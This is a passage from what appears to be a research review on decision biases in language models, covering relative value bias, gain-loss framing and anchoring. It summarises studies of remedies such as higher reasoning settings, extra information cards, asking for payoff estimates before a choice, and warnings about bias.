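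That minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. The total fell by 17.7 points, but this unavoidable part fell by only 7.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came from answers varying less between repeats, and most of the systematic disagreement remained.

The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in general. They contradicted themselves mostly when one gamble offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize, possibly because choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a dollar price draws attention to the size of the prize. The comparison prompt may similarly draw attention to which machine won. If so, even the highest reasoning setting might reduce the prompt's effect without removing it.

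At the highest settings, the models also wrote about ten times as much visible text on average, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hidden reasoning. However, Gemini's inconsistency fell even though its visible answers did not get longer.

### More consistent choices in bandit tasks

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how thinking affects models' choices in two bandit tasks. One task had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The models saw only the outcomes of the options they chose, so they had to try an option to learn about it.

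Zhang and colleagues asked three conversational models either to answer at once or to think out loud first. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in thinking off and on, and OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort. Thinking generally made choices less random. It also led models to explore by trying options they knew little about. In the two-option task, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the option with the best average so far in 84% of rounds without thinking and 91% with it. For o3-mini, the figure hardly changed, at 96% and 95%.

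In the task with drifting payoffs, thinking greatly reduced the models' losses from poor choices, but people still did best. Even with thinking, the models were poor at seeking out options whose payoffs might have changed.

Choosing less randomly helps only if the model values the options correctly. A model that overvalues options that won earlier comparisons will choose them more often as its choices become more consistent. If reasoning only made choices more consistent, it would make the relative value bias more visible.

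Some evidence suggests that reasoning also improves the estimates. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, used a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning was the main factor behind strong performance, and it greatly improved how well models drew conclusions. The slot-machine record supplies all the evidence in advance, so the model only has to draw a conclusion from it.

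Researchers could separate the two effects by rerunning the slot-machine task on the same model, using both kinds of record with thinking on and off, and fitting ω and β in each case. If thinking lowered ω, the model would be judging outcomes more absolutely, whereas if β alone rose, it would be following the same distorted values more consistently. The model's written reasoning might also show whether it averaged payoffs or counted wins, although such text does not always reveal what determined the answer.

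### More information instead of more reasoning

Another possible remedy is to give the model more facts about each option, so that the wording matters less. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in November 2026 for *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using four scenarios in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares were at risk. In one scenario, the model chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another version of that scenario described the same safe option as 400 people dying for certain.

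Before choosing, the model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards about topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. In a control condition, it could read none. Six models made 11,519 choices, all without a reasoning step. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the prompt described gains rather than losses.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
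|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards reduced the gap in 17 of 18 cases. But Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to count a gap as small only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew.

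Even the reductions in bias may overstate the benefit of reasoning. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the safe option under loss wording without making it less sensitive to wording. The conditions with cards also used a different prompt format, in which the model chose cards in one step and made its decision in another.

For slot machines, this suggests that adding facts to a comparison record, such as each machine's highest payoff, might not stop a model from relying on which machine won, because the original record already contained everything the model needed.

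### Asking for estimates before the choice

Unlike a higher reasoning setting, an instruction to estimate each payoff specifies what the model should calculate. It is also the only one of these remedies that has been tested on relative value bias. In the January 2024 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the incongruent pairs above 90% in both models, but only with a neutral record.

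*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to correct the biases of twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. The first was a similar instruction, one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximizes *expected utility*, the average benefit of an option's possible outcomes. This increased rational answers by only about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs. The slot-machine prompts already told the models to win as much money as possible, so adding this sentence to them would probably have little effect.

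Bini and colleagues then added a four-step procedure. The model had to list each option's possible outcomes, assign each outcome a utility, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the results. On three questions about gambles, the share of rational answers was about 10 points lower than with the investor sentence alone, but the margin of error was about 15 points.

The order in which the models wrote their answers may explain the failure. Bini and colleagues' sample prompt requires the choice first, then an explanation of fewer than 50 words. If they kept this format for the four-step version, the models named an option before writing any of the steps. A language model produces text in order, so a calculation that comes after the choice cannot affect it. In the slot-machine version, both estimates came before the choice.

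The same problem affects Ge and colleagues' results on explanations. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to maximizing payoffs, and asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. But the prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order of the two mattered.

In one version of five anchoring scenarios, Kraishan instructed the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five, whereas more thinking had not reliably reduced it. With so few scenarios, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). PrePair similarly has a judge assess each answer alone before comparing them, and it helped weaker judges most.

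These results favour asking for specific numbers before the choice rather than a general explanation. A developer could also request the estimates for each machine separately, so that the model never considers two machines at once while estimating. The record would still contain the old comparisons unless the developer removed them.

### Warning the model about bias

A warning identifies a mistake without explaining how to avoid it. Bini and colleagues tested a long warning by adding a summary of prospect theory to the investor sentence. Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. The summary described five human tendencies, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains, and ended with an instruction to avoid these mistakes.

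The warning backfired, lowering the share of rational answers by about 29 points and raising the share of typically human answers by about 20 compared with the investor sentence alone. These figures come from the same three questions as the four-step test, so they may not hold more widely.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. The models may instead have copied the behaviour the summary described. This would fit the results of Yechiam and Tarabeih, in which models showed loss aversion even when the prompt called it a bias. A detailed account of how people choose may influence a model more than a closing instruction to choose differently.

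Austin and colleagues' short warning about option names usually helped when the names were misleading but hurt when the names were helpful. The models seem to have discounted the names in general instead of checking them against the payoffs.

A warning against comparisons could have the same side effect. In the old pairs, a machine's wins are a good guide to which machine pays more, so a model that discounts them might lose the benefit of the comparison prompt. A more precise warning would state that each machine's wins depend on its old partner and matter only for choices within that pair. No published study appears to have tested either warning on relative value bias.
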